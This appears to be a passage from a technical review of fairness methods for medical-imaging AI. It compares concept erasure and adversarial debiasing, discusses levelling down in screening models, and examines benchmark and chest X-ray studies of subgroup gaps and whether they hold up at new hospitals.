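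*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the group averages are equal, no linear predictor of A can have a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, including cross-entropy. A linear probe fitted to the same data therefore has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Adversarial training lacks this guarantee, which covers only linear probes and the data used to compute the formula. On new people, the averages will differ slightly. LEACE would also do nothing to the representation with values of 0 in one group and −1 or 1 in the other, because the averages are already equal.

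Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*, list a version of LEACE that protects against quadratic predictors and another erasure method that protects against one kind of nonlinear function. They object that such methods count group information as removed when a chosen probe or adversary fails to recover it. Their own method instead makes a set of statistics chosen by the user equal across groups, so its guarantee depends on that choice.

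### Why overall and within-class erasure conflict

Like DANN, LEACE does not use the outcome when it removes group information. He et al. prove that this causes a problem whenever group and outcome are associated. If linear probes cannot detect the group in the whole population, and a linear score can still separate ill from healthy people on average, then a linear probe can detect the group among people with the same outcome.

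The proof is short. Suppose a linear score reveals nothing about the group beyond the diagnosis, so that its average is g₁ for ill people and g₀ for healthy people in both groups. The difference between the two groups' overall averages is then

(π₂ − π₁) × (g₁ − g₀)

Erasing group information in the whole population requires this quantity to be zero. If the base rates differ, that happens only when g₁ equals g₀, and the score then carries no information about the disease.

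If 20 percent of group 1 and 60 percent of group 2 are ill, a score that averages 1 for ill people and 0 for healthy people averages 0.2 in group 1 and 0.6 in group 2. LEACE has to lower group 2's scores by 0.4 relative to people in group 1 with the same diagnosis to make these averages equal while keeping the same difference between ill and healthy people within each group. The score then reveals information about group among people with the same diagnosis. The shift also makes ill people in group 2 harder to distinguish from healthy people in group 1, because their average scores now differ by 0.6 instead of 1.

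He and colleagues use this to predict the cost. If scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread everywhere, and the AUROC for the disease within each group is α, the AUROC for comparing ill people in group 2 with healthy people in group 1 falls to

Φ((1 − (π₂ − π₁)) × Φ⁻¹(α))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For α = 0.85, this is 0.73. These comparisons make up half of all comparisons between an ill and a healthy person in the example. The opposite comparisons, between ill people in group 1 and healthy people in group 2, become easier but are much rarer, so the overall AUROC falls from 0.85 to about 0.80. Meanwhile, the same score identifies the group among people with the same diagnosis with an AUROC of about 0.66.

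The conflict also arises with nonlinear methods. If Z were completely independent of the group, which is the goal of DANN, any useful score computed from Z would still have to depend on the group within at least one outcome class. This is the same conflict as between demographic parity and equalized odds, and it is why marginal training on Parikh and colleagues' Dutch census data hid sex overall but not among people with the same outcome.

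Equal base rates remove the conflict, but the representation can still reveal the group within each class. Suppose the outcome and the group are independent fair coin tosses, and the representation Z is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Z alone gives no information about the group, but Z and the outcome together determine it.

### An eraser that works within outcome classes

He and colleagues therefore changed LEACE's target. Their version, TC-LEACE, calculates the difference between the groups' averages separately for ill and healthy people. It then removes the resulting directions, of which there are usually two. Calculating the formula requires group and outcome labels, but the same formula applies to everyone, so it works on new people without those labels.

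Among people with the same outcome, every linear score has the same average in both groups on the data used for the calculation. The groups' overall averages can still differ, but only by the amount that their different outcome rates produce. This is a linear counterpart of CDANN's target, and it does not remove nonlinear group information within each outcome class.

The team compared both erasers on CelebA, using one facial attribute as the outcome and another as the sensitive attribute. They chose 100 pairs of attributes in advance, and 85 had enough images for every combination of values. The base rates differed by 0 to 68 percentage points. The representations came from four general-purpose encoders. The ranges below give the lowest and highest of the four encoders' averages after LEACE.

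| Probe for the sensitive attribute | AUROC after LEACE |
|---|---|
| Linear, on the data used to calculate the eraser | 0.50 |
| Linear, on new images | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Neural network, on new images | 0.86 to 0.90 |
| Best probe on new images with the same outcome | 0.86 to 0.90 |

All 85 pairs would have passed an audit that used only a linear probe. But within outcome classes, LEACE left between 91.5 and 97.3 percent of the probes' original advantage over guessing. On most pairs, a nonlinear probe of the whole population would have been enough to detect the remaining information. Its AUROC differed from the within-class AUROC by only about 0.003 on average, though the difference grew with the strength of the association between the two attributes.

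The predicted loss of AUROC was accurate for linear classifiers, differing from the measured loss by 0.002 to 0.003 on average for comparisons between groups. Neural networks lost very little AUROC, because LEACE had hidden the information only from linear classifiers. TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the loss for linear classifiers in the third of pairs with the strongest associations, but was slightly worse than LEACE in the third with the weakest. Across all 85 pairs, its advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

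### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

The association between the sensitive attribute and the outcome is much stronger in the medical case. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and the tube is visible on an X-ray. A study by He and colleagues used 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, with a collapsed lung as the outcome and a chest tube as the sensitive attribute. The tube reveals a patient's treatment history rather than a demographic characteristic. Among images with a tube, 88 percent showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of the others.

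The table gives AUROCs for representations from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays.

| | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

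After LEACE, a probe still detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis. Across all patients, the best probe reached only 0.804, below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone gives by the earlier formula for a perfect diagnosis. An auditor who compared only those last two scores might wrongly conclude that the representation reveals nothing beyond the diagnosis. LEACE had lowered the overall score by making patients with different diagnoses harder to compare, without removing the information about tubes.

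LEACE also damaged the linear classifier for collapsed lungs, as the proof predicts. Treated patients had been easier to detect than untreated ones, but became harder to detect after erasure. TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of this loss and left almost the same amount of information within each diagnosis as LEACE. It would still have looked like the worse eraser in an audit of the whole population (0.857 against 0.804 for LEACE), because it keeps the association between treatment and diagnosis.

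Another method predicts each part of the representation from the sensitive attribute and subtracts the prediction. Because this removes the overall difference between groups, including the part due to the diagnosis, it made the tube easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. The neural network probe's AUROC was 0.07 to 0.14 higher than with no erasure, depending on the encoder.

### Auditing within outcome classes

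An audit should therefore report the best probe's AUROC for the whole population and for each outcome class separately. For DANN, the overall AUROC shows whether training reached its target, and reaching that target may itself cause a high AUROC within the classes. For CDANN, the audit should compare the overall AUROC with the AUROC from predicting group from the outcome alone. A higher overall AUROC proves that Z contains further group information, but a lower one does not rule this out.

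Separate figures for each class matter because an average can hide a class in which the probe does well, and because results for small classes are unreliable. In the Dunedin data, each test set contained only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung, and the data for choosing between probes had at most nine. He and colleagues therefore had to choose probes by their performance on the whole population, which sometimes selected the weaker one. For BiomedCLIP, another encoder they tried, the chosen probes had an AUROC of 0.648 within diagnoses after LEACE, while the neural network alone reached 0.731.

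## Effects on subgroup gaps when training and test data come from the same population

A subgroup gap can narrow because predictions improve for the worse-served group or because they get worse for the better-served group, which is called levelling down. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's census test showed levelling down. Researchers in medicine and computer vision have since found similar or larger losses, even when the training and test data come from the same population.

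### Levelling down in a cancer screening model

Suppose a model screens for lung cancer, and each of two groups contains 100 people who will develop it. The table compares standard training with three alternatives.

| | Found in group 1 | Found in group 2 | Gap | Missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 90 | 70 | 20 | 40 |
| Improved for group 2 | 90 | 78 | 12 | 32 |
| Equalised by lowering group 1 | 78 | 78 | 0 | 44 |
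| Equalised by lowering both groups | 65 | 65 | 0 | 70 |

The second model finds the most cancers, but someone who looked only at the gap would choose one of the last two. Compared with the second model, the third misses 12 more people with cancer in group 1 and finds no more in group 2. The fourth is worse for both groups than standard training.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes a similar screening system that underestimates Black patients' cancer risk. A developer can first change the least confident "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk". This finds more cancers but raises more false alarms, which is reasonable when a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary scan. Eventually, further changes would cause too many false alarms, but a gap remains. The developer can then close the gap by changing some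 white patients' predictions from high risk to low risk. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to this last step because it harms white patients without helping Black patients.

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that where accurate prediction is valuable in itself, as in medicine, levelling down harms people and benefits no one. It can also stigmatise the group it is meant to help and draw attention away from more difficult remedies, such as better data and better access to care. Few theories of justice support it. Prioritarians, for example, give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, who gain nothing from levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues blame the habit of measuring fairness only by differences between groups, which they call "strict egalitarianism by default".

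They propose minimum rates instead. A hospital might require the model to find at least 75 percent of cancers in every group, and then choose the most accurate model that does so. In the table, this rule would exclude the first and last models, and it would not favour the third model over the second.

Equality between groups matters more when a benefit is scarce. Zong and colleagues give the example of intensive care beds, where a bed given to one patient is unavailable to others. A model that overestimates one group's need therefore directly harms the other group. Diagnosis is different, since finding cancer in one patient does not usually prevent a doctor from finding it in another.

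### Why methods lower the better-served group

A method that maximises accuracy while requiring equal rates will often level down by design, making the better-served group worse off. Changing a prediction reduces expected accuracy only slightly if the model was unsure of it, and each group has some unsure cases. Raising group 2 to group 1's level would mean changing many confident predictions, so moving the groups towards each other loses less accuracy. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof that this strategy is optimal for a well-calibrated classifier. They also ran two popular fairness toolkits on standard examples, and in both the better-served group did worse while the other did better.

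This strategy works only if the model can tell the groups apart. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that if it cannot, a fairness method may reduce the gap by lowering performance for everyone. DANN partly meets this condition, because its encoder still receives the image and can treat the groups differently, even though its prediction head cannot tell them apart if training succeeds.

Large networks have a further problem, which Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, trace to how well they fit their training data. A network that classifies every training image correctly has no errors in either group, so a penalty on the difference in errors has nothing to correct. The gap appears only on new images. If Vₐ is the error that group a suffers because the network learned from a limited sample, then

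gap on new images ≈ |V₁ − V₂|

A method can reduce this gap by helping the network generalise better for the worse-served group. It can also reduce the gap by worsening the network's performance until it is equally poor for both groups, since random guessing has no gap.

The argument applies more directly to an adversary that receives only the risk score and the true outcome than to one that receives Z. Once the scores match the outcomes on the training data, they add no information about the group beyond what the outcomes provide, so the first adversary has nothing more to learn from them. The second can still learn, because Z may contain information about the group even when every prediction is correct.

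The adversarial method that Zietlow and colleagues tested did no better than the other existing fairness methods. They used CelebA, with sex as the sensitive attribute and 13 other facial attributes as outcomes, and compared each method with the same network trained without it. The methods included oversampling, penalties on the gap between groups, and an adversary that removed group information from the network's embeddings. All of them lowered accuracy for both groups.

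The team's own method generated extra training images for whichever group had the lowest accuracy. With 10,000 original images, it raised that group's accuracy only from 85.7 to 85.9 percent, and the gap in true positive rates grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points. In a harder test that divided people by both sex and outcome and used 160,000 images, the lowest group accuracy rose from 61.7 to 68.1 percent and the gap in true positive rates between the sexes fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4 to 85.8 percent. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging models by their lowest group accuracy and collecting more data for that group.

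### Chest X-rays and the rival of balanced training

*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, by Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), is the most direct medical test of levelling down. They compared standard training with nine alternatives on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, which together contain about 600,000 images. They trained networks to detect a collapsed lung, a fracture or the absence of any disease. The sensitive attributes were race and ethnicity, sex, and age in four bands.

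One alternative was group-balanced training, which draws images from small groups more often so that every group counts equally. It needs no adversary and no change to the loss. Four methods aimed for equalized odds, and one of them used an adversary. Three others tried to improve performance for the worst-served group by giving more weight to groups or images with high errors. The last method trained a separate model for each group.

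The adversary received the risk score and the true outcome, as in the method of Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, whereas CDANN's adversary receives the representation instead of the risk score. The results therefore show the effects of enforcing equalized odds during training, which CDANN would also achieve if it reached its target.

The team used the bootstrap to compare each method with group-balanced training. They resampled the test images with replacement 250 times and recalculated the difference each time, which gave a range of plausible values for that difference. No method significantly outperformed group-balanced training on any measure, including the AUROC of the worst-served group. Group-balanced training sometimes did better than standard training.

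The adversary also failed to close the gaps in this comparison, and much of that failure came from how the team chose the adversary's weight. For every method, they selected the settings with the highest worst-group AUROC on validation data. A stronger penalty did not raise any group's AUROC, so they ended up with weak penalties, which left the gaps largely intact.

The team therefore also varied the weight directly, using race and ethnicity as the sensitive attribute and the absence of disease as the outcome. At large weights, the adversary achieved equalized odds, reducing the gaps in true and false positive rates to about zero, but AUROC fell sharply in every group and calibration got worse. Two penalties that compared the groups' scores directly, without an adversary, had the same effect, so the instability of adversarial training is unlikely to be the main cause of these losses.

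Equalized odds does not in itself force a model to make errors, but X-rays may be harder to read for some groups than for others. In that case, if every group must have the same AUROC, it cannot exceed the best achievable for the hardest group. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older patients' other illnesses make their X-rays harder to interpret. If so, closing the age gap would require worse predictions for younger patients.

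Some of the measured gap may also come from errors in the labels, which removing age information from the representations would not correct. A program had labelled the MIMIC-CXR images from radiologists' reports. A radiologist on the team checked 1,200 reports that the program had labelled as showing no disease and agreed with only 64 percent of the labels. The labels were least accurate for patients over 80 and most accurate for those under 40, which matches the models' performance across age groups.

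### The same loss in hospital records

In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) found similar losses with models trained on medical records. They trained networks on three databases, the largest with more than eight million patients, to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. They tested 25 combinations of database, outcome and sensitive attribute.

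They penalized differences between the groups' risk scores, either among all patients or among those with the same outcome, instead of using an adversary. They tried ten weights for each penalty. The penalties aim for the same equality of scores that DANN and CDANN would produce, so the study tests that goal rather than the adversarial procedure.

Networks trained without a penalty had clear gaps between groups. When they predicted readmission to Stanford's hospitals, the AUROC was 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for White patients and 0.78 for Asian patients, although the scores were nearly calibrated in each group. Penalties usually brought the groups' scores closer together, but they caused what Pfohl and colleagues call "nearly-universal degradation" of performance within groups. In one case, a penalty meant to equalise true positive rates between the sexes slightly increased the difference.

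### MEDFAIR's 18 comparisons

MEDFAIR, the benchmark by Zong and colleagues, tested an adversary on the representation, which the X-ray and hospital studies did not. It compared 11 methods on skin photographs, eye images, CT scans, brain scans and chest X-rays. Its same-population tests cover 18 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute.

Three of the methods try to remove group information adversarially: LAFTR, CFair and Learning Not to Learn, which reduces the mutual information between the features and the group. For each method and combination, the team tried 20 settings, with adversary weights from 0.01 to 5. They chose the model with the highest worst-group AUROC among those that no other model beat for every group. This rule, like the one in the X-ray study, favours weak adversaries if strong ones reduce AUROC.

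The table gives the average rank of six of the methods, where 1 is the best and 11 the worst. SWAD, the last method, averages a network's weights over many training steps and does not use group labels.

| | Overall AUROC | Worst-group AUROC | Gap in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 4.63 | 5.12 | 5.64 |
| Group-balanced training | 5.52 | 6.13 | 7.49 |
| LAFTR | 5.25 | 4.55 | 5.58 |
| CFair | 6.22 | 6.60 | 6.38 |
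| Learning Not to Learn | 7.80 | 7.05 | 5.64 |
| SWAD | 2.80 | 2.79 | 6.41 |

No method was significantly better than standard training on any of the three measures. LAFTR did slightly better than standard training for the worst-served group. CFair, the most similar of the three to CDANN, did worse than standard training on every measure. Learning Not to Learn tied with standard training in rank on subgroup gaps but had clearly lower AUROCs.

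The test could have missed a modest benefit, because with 11 methods and 18 combinations, two average ranks must differ by about 3.6 places to count as significantly different. But the individual results do not suggest one. Compared with standard training, LAFTR narrowed the gap in 8 of the 18 combinations and improved results for the worst-served group in 9, about as many as expected by chance.

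The ranks also give small datasets as much weight as large ones. One eye dataset has only 420 images, so its test set would contain about three diseased eyes from patients under 60. LAFTR increased the age gap there from 0.25 to 0.39, but so few cases provide little evidence about the method. The chest X-ray datasets are far larger, so their results are more reliable.

| | Worst-group AUROC, standard | Worst-group AUROC, LAFTR | Gap, standard | Gap, LAFTR |
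|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, age | 0.784 | 0.835 | 0.103 | 0.050 |
| CheXpert, sex | 0.881 | 0.876 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| CheXpert, race | 0.878 | 0.880 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| MIMIC-CXR, age | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0.053 | 0.049 |
| MIMIC-CXR, sex | 0.856 | 0.854 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| MIMIC-CXR, race | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.009 | 0.008 |

The AUROC gaps for sex and race were so small that no method could reduce them much. But groups with equal AUROCs can still have different error rates at a given threshold. In the X-ray study, Black and White patients had similar AUROCs but different true and false positive rates.

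Group-balanced training did worse here than in the X-ray study. It failed most clearly with age, where worst-group AUROC fell to 0.61 on CheXpert and 0.71 on MIMIC-CXR. People under 20 make up less than 1 percent of each collection, so balancing across age bands repeats the same few images very often, which may be why it failed. It is an easy baseline for judging an adversary, but it is not reliably better than standard training.

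Zong and colleagues found a simpler intervention that did help. Among models from standard training, they chose the one with the best worst-group AUROC instead of the best overall performance. This significantly improved results for the worst-served group without significantly reducing overall AUROC. A study that applies such a rule only to its adversarial method could therefore mistake the effect of the rule for the effect of the adversary.

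### Results in favour of adversarial training

The strongest result for an adversary in MEDFAIR is for age on CheXpert, where LAFTR halved the gap by raising the worst-served group's AUROC by 0.05. Overall AUROC fell only from 0.881 to 0.877. On about 10,000 skin images, LAFTR reduced the gap between the sexes from 0.033 to 0.005, and both worst-group and overall AUROC rose.

It is less clear that hiding the group caused these gains. SWAD, which does not hide the group, did better than LAFTR in both cases. On CheXpert, SWAD had a worst-group AUROC of 0.845, an age gap of 0.048 and an overall AUROC of 0.888. Better generalisation can evidently narrow a gap by itself, as Zietlow and colleagues argue. LAFTR's large gain on CheXpert also did not recur on MIMIC-CXR, which also contains chest X-rays.

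Recent medical papers report larger improvements, but they usually combine an adversary with other methods. Sha and colleagues' stroke system had an AUROC of 0.925, and its performance for the worst-served group was within 1.7 percent of the average. However, the system also gives extra weight to the group with the highest error, which directly targets the gap between the worst-served group and the average.

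Gao and colleagues report that FairREAD significantly reduced unfairness on CheXpert while maintaining accuracy. FairREAD first removes demographic information from the image representation, then adds the patient's recorded sex, age and race back in a controlled way. It also sets a separate decision threshold for each group to bring the true positive and true negative rates as close together as possible. Such thresholds can narrow gaps in error rates without any adversary. The result supports carefully combining image and demographic information, but is weak evidence for hiding the group from the prediction.

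The clearest evidence that partial removal can help comes from the X-ray experiments of Parikh and colleagues, where moderate alignment without an adversary narrowed the equalized odds gaps with almost no loss in AUROC. Yang and colleagues, in a much larger study of medical images, also report more favourable results for DANN and CDANN than these benchmarks show.

### Heart ultrasound and newer models

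The benchmarks used networks that are small by current standards. Zhang and colleagues trained a 121-layer network and Zong and colleagues an 18-layer one, both pretrained on everyday photographs. Developers now often start from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on millions of medical images or videos. These may generalise better and so have smaller subgroup gaps before adversarial training. They may also encode group information more thoroughly, and if the foundation model stays frozen, adversarial training can change only the layers on top of it. The older benchmarks don't show which of these effects matters most.

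In *Multi-View Echocardiographic Embedding for Accessible AI Development*, Tohyama, Han and colleagues (2025) started from EchoPrime, a foundation model trained on over 12 million pairs of heart ultrasound videos and reports. They trained a new encoder to combine the videos from each examination into a single representation. Gradient reversal layers connected this encoder to adversaries for sex and race, with adversary weights from 0 to 1. The team then froze the encoder and trained simple classifiers for 21 heart conditions and measurements, using 7,169 examinations in all.

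Without an adversary, the new encoder raised the average AUROC by 0.084 over EchoPrime's representation, but it also made sex and race easier to predict. An adversary weight of 0.1 gave the best AUROCs, 0.090 above EchoPrime's, with no significant change in how well classifiers could predict sex or race. Larger weights made sex somewhat harder to predict but did not clearly do the same for race, and they substantially reduced diagnostic performance.

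Performance differed between racial groups, and neither the new encoder nor adversary weights of 0.1 and 0.2 measurably reduced these differences (p = 0.622), although a study of this size could miss a small effect. In separate analyses of four heart conditions, weights of 0.5 or more lowered performance for every subgroup. At a weight of 1, the largest losses were in the two conditions that initially had the clearest disparities.

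Because race remained predictable, the study cannot show how removing race information from the representation would affect racial gaps. It does show that adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy without removing that information or narrowing the gaps. Tohyama and colleagues tested only one foundation model on data from one hospital, so adversarial training may work better with other models or data.

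### Diabetes and the noise in small groups

Small groups make gaps hard to measure. *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* (Yata, Jena and colleagues, 2026) used gradient reversal to hide age in a dataset of 768 women of Pima heritage, and compared the resulting recall (true positive rate) with that of logistic regression. In the main test set of 154 women, recall among women over 50 rose from 0.56 to 0.78, but the gap between the highest and lowest recall across age groups grew from 0.10 to 0.22.

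The published rates imply the following counts.

| Age | Women with diabetes | Found by logistic regression | Found with the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| 30 to 50 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| Over 50 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| All | 54 | 34 | 34 |

Both models found 34 of the 54 cases. The adversarial model found two more cases among women over 50 and one fewer in each of the other groups. Recall for women over 50 went from the lowest of any group to the highest, which made the model much less fair as measured by the gap in recall between groups, even though the lowest recall in any group rose slightly, from 0.556 to 0.563.

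Neither judgement is reliable, because only nine women over 50 have diabetes and each one changes the group's recall by 11 percentage points. If a model finds 7 of the 9, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true recall runs from about 0.40 to 0.97. If it finds 5, the interval runs from 0.21 to 0.86.

Chance also makes gaps look larger than they are. If a model had the same true recall of 0.63 in all three age groups, the highest and lowest recalls measured in samples of 16, 29 and 9 cases would still differ by about 0.21 on average. Yata and colleagues measured almost exactly this gap with the adversary.

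In repeats of the experiment with five other random divisions of the data, the adversary reduced the average gap from 0.33 to 0.30, but the standard deviation was more than 0.27. The gap fell in three divisions, rose in one and did not change in one.

The comparison has other weaknesses, which Yata and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the adversary weight using the same test set they used for the main results, and they compared the adversarially trained network with logistic regression, a different kind of model. With the adversary weight set to zero, the network found 35 of the 54 cases, one more than with the adversary. The adversary could still identify the age group of 62 percent of the women, compared with 47 percent for always guessing the largest group.

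A study needs roughly 360 people with the disease in each group to estimate a recall of about 63 percent to within 5 percentage points. Even the largest image collections can fall short. In CheXpert, about 5 percent of the images come from Black patients, and 2.4 percent of those images show a fracture. A test set of one sixth of the collection, the share that Zhang and colleagues used, would contain only about 50 images of fractures in Black patients.

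## DANN and CDANN in a study of thousands of medical-imaging models

The most favourable evidence for adversarial removal in medical imaging comes from a study that also tested it on patients from other hospitals. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR and evaluated them both there and on five outside collections of chest X-rays. The number is the product of:

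- four tasks: detecting an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs (effusion), or the absence of any disease,
- four attributes: age, race, sex, and sex combined with race,
- six training algorithms,
- twelve randomly drawn settings per algorithm,
- three random starting points.

The team therefore trained 576 models with each algorithm and 216 for each pair of task and attribute. Besides DANN and CDANN, it used standard training, group-balanced training, GroupDRO (which gives more weight to the groups with the highest errors) and a method that averages a network's weights during training.

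The subgroup gap in this study measures only mistakes that leave ill patients undiagnosed. It is the difference in false negative rates for the three diseases and the difference in false positive rates for the absence of disease, where a false positive means calling an ill patient healthy. The team compared patients aged 80 to 100 with those aged 18 to 40, Black patients with White patients, women with men, and Black women with White men.

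The outside collections contain about 497,000 images from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. The team repeated the same-population tests on 32,259 skin images and 6,800 eye images.

### Models that encode more have larger gaps

Standard models encoded all four attributes, and their gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points. To see whether the encoding was related to the gaps, Yang and colleagues probed each encoder with logistic regression and compared the probe's AUROC with the model's subgroup gap. They excluded models whose AUROC for the disease was below 0.7.

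| Task | Attribute | Correlation (R) |
|---|---|---|
| No disease | Age | 0.82 |
| No disease | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

These are strong correlations. Decodability statistically accounts for 35 to 67 percent of the variation in the gap. Judging by the published P values, each correlation is based on about 24 to 34 data points, far fewer than the 216 models trained for each pair.

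Yang and colleagues interpret the correlation as a sign that models use demographic shortcuts, although they acknowledge that a model can encode an attribute without using it. The correlation doesn't establish that the models use these shortcuts, because the models also differ in their algorithms and settings. Suppose every standard model had a decodability of 0.9 and a gap of 20 points, and every GroupDRO model had a decodability of 0.8 and a gap of 5 points. The correlation would be perfect even if GroupDRO narrowed the gap by giving more weight to badly served patients and lowered decodability only as a side effect. A better test would change only how much group information the models encode.

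Base rates offer another explanation, at least for age. In Yang and colleagues' preprint, 64.0 percent of the MIMIC-CXR images of patients aged 18 to 40 show no disease, compared with 23.3 percent at ages 80 to 100. Suppose a model separates ill from healthy patients equally well in both groups (AUROC 0.85) and is perfectly calibrated in each. If its scores follow the usual bell curves and the threshold is 50 percent, it calls 37 percent of the ill younger patients healthy, but only 6 percent of the ill older ones.

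This gap of 31 points is about as large as the largest in the chest X-ray tests, yet the model reads both groups' images equally well. Its risk estimates are correct because they take age into account, so age must be decodable from its representation. Good calibration can therefore increase both decodability and the gap. Whether age is then a harmful shortcut depends on whether the difference in base rates holds elsewhere.

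Yang and colleagues checked the role of base rates by rebalancing the test set so that disease was equally common in every combination of age and race. Significant gaps remained, and they concluded that base rates are only part of the explanation. But rebalancing the test set changes how many ill and healthy patients each group contains, with little effect on a fixed model's error rates among the ill. The model has already learned the unequal base rates from its training data, so checking their role would require rebalancing those data instead.

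The probe is also linear, so a low score may mean only that the group information takes a form that logistic regression cannot detect, as happened in He and colleagues' tests of LEACE. A linear probe is still informative about a model with a linear prediction head, because that head can also use only linear patterns.

### Closing the gap at home

Standard models for detecting an enlarged heart had a 20-point gap between the oldest and youngest patients. Some DANN and GroupDRO models closed this gap with a similar AUROC, while group-balanced training reduced gaps only in some cases. The pattern held for other diseases and attributes, and when the team measured performance by the worst-served group's AUROC.

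On the eye images, the age gap was even larger, at 43 points, and the methods could again reduce gaps with little loss of AUROC. On the skin images, the gaps were below 2 points, so most models did well, including those from standard training.

The article gives no separate numerical effect for CDANN in any of these tests. It plots the models as points and describes the best of them, which with DANN removed nearly all of the 20-point gap. The text reports CDANN's result only for a variant in which one network predicted 14 findings at once. In that variant, both DANN and CDANN produced models with small gaps and minimal loss of AUROC. This is evidence that either method can work, but it doesn't show which works better.

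Equal false negative rates also fall short of equalized odds, which requires equal false positive rates as well. In MIMIC-CXR, 6.8 percent of the youngest patients' images and 22.9 percent of the oldest patients' show an enlarged heart. Suppose a model finds 80 percent of the cases in each group and flags 30 percent of each group's images overall. It satisfies demographic parity and has no gap on the study's main measure, but its false positive rate is 26 percent among the youngest patients and 15 percent among the oldest.

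Yang and colleagues found that gaps in the two kinds of error usually rose and fell together, so most of their fair models probably did not behave like this. The finding also suggests that DANN's fairest models had not reached marginal invariance, because a useful model with marginal invariance cannot equalise both error rates when base rates differ.

### Calibration, precision and F1

Models with smaller subgroup gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups. The team measured calibration by the average distance between predicted risks and observed rates. For recognising the absence of disease, the correlation between the calibration gap and the subgroup gap was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex combined with race.

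Age is affected because the base rate of having no disease differs between age groups. If patients with the same outcome had the same distribution of scores in both age groups, a score that meant a 50 percent chance of no disease for the youngest patients would mean about 15 percent for the oldest. A doctor who read that score as 50 percent for an older patient would be far too reassured. The calibration gaps grew consistently as the error gaps shrank, but the correlations don't measure how large the calibration gaps became.

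For both effusion and the absence of disease, fairer models also had lower average precision, which summarises the share of positive predictions that are correct across thresholds, and lower F1 scores, which combine precision with the true positive rate. AUROC can miss such losses because it does not depend on how common the disease is. The finding that fairer models lose little performance on data from the same source as their training data therefore applies to AUROC, and a hospital that needs few false alarms or accurate risk estimates may see a larger loss.

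### Fairness in a new hospital

A model's AUROC on MIMIC-CXR predicted its AUROC on other datasets well, but its subgroup gap on MIMIC-CXR did not reliably predict its gap on the others. For effusion and age, the two gaps had a correlation of 0.98, so models that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR were also fairer elsewhere. For a collapsed lung with sex and race combined, the correlation was −0.50, so models that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative for five of the 16 pairs of task and attribute, and positive but below 0.5 for three more.

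In the negative example, the MIMIC-CXR test set contains only about 75 images of Black women with a collapsed lung, based on the rates in the preprint, so each missed case raises their false negative rate by 1.3 percentage points. The P value of 0.004 accounts for the number of models compared, but not for the uncertainty from having so few patients.

To explain why fairness can fail to transfer, Yang and colleagues split the new gap into the old gap and the change in each group's error rate:

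gap in the new hospital = gap at home + rise in group 1's error rate − rise in group 2's error rate

The main example is a standard model that recognises the absence of disease, trained on CheXpert, from Stanford, and then applied to MIMIC-CXR, from Boston. On the Stanford data, it called ill women and ill men healthy at nearly the same rate, with an insignificant gap of −0.1 percentage points. On the Boston data, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, and the reported gap was 3.2 points.

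The printed figures add up to 3.0 points. They would give 3.2 if the gap at Stanford had been 0.1 points in the other direction, so the discrepancy may be a sign error. Either way, almost all of the gap comes from the move, and making the model fairer at Stanford could not have prevented it.

The formula is an accounting identity, so it shows where the change occurred but not why. The share of images with no disease was 10.0 percent at Stanford and 39.8 percent in Boston, but this difference alone would not change a fixed model's error rate among ill patients. The images of ill patients must have differed between the two hospitals, or the hospitals must have labelled them differently, and the difference must have been larger for women.

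The same identity shows how a negative correlation can arise. Suppose moving to a new hospital raises every model's error rate by 3 points more for women than for men. A model with no gap at its original hospital then has a 3-point gap at the new one, while a model whose error rate was originally 3 points lower for women has no gap, but only because the two biases cancel out.

Across all the cases the team decomposed, the unequal effect of the move was a substantial part of the new gap. The worked example uses standard training, so it does not show whether DANN or CDANN makes the effect of a move more equal.

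### Choosing a model before seeing the new hospital

A developer usually has to choose a model without data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues therefore compared eight selection rules that use only data from the training population. They applied each rule only to models whose AUROC was within 5 percent of the best standard model's, across 42 combinations of outside collection, task and attribute.

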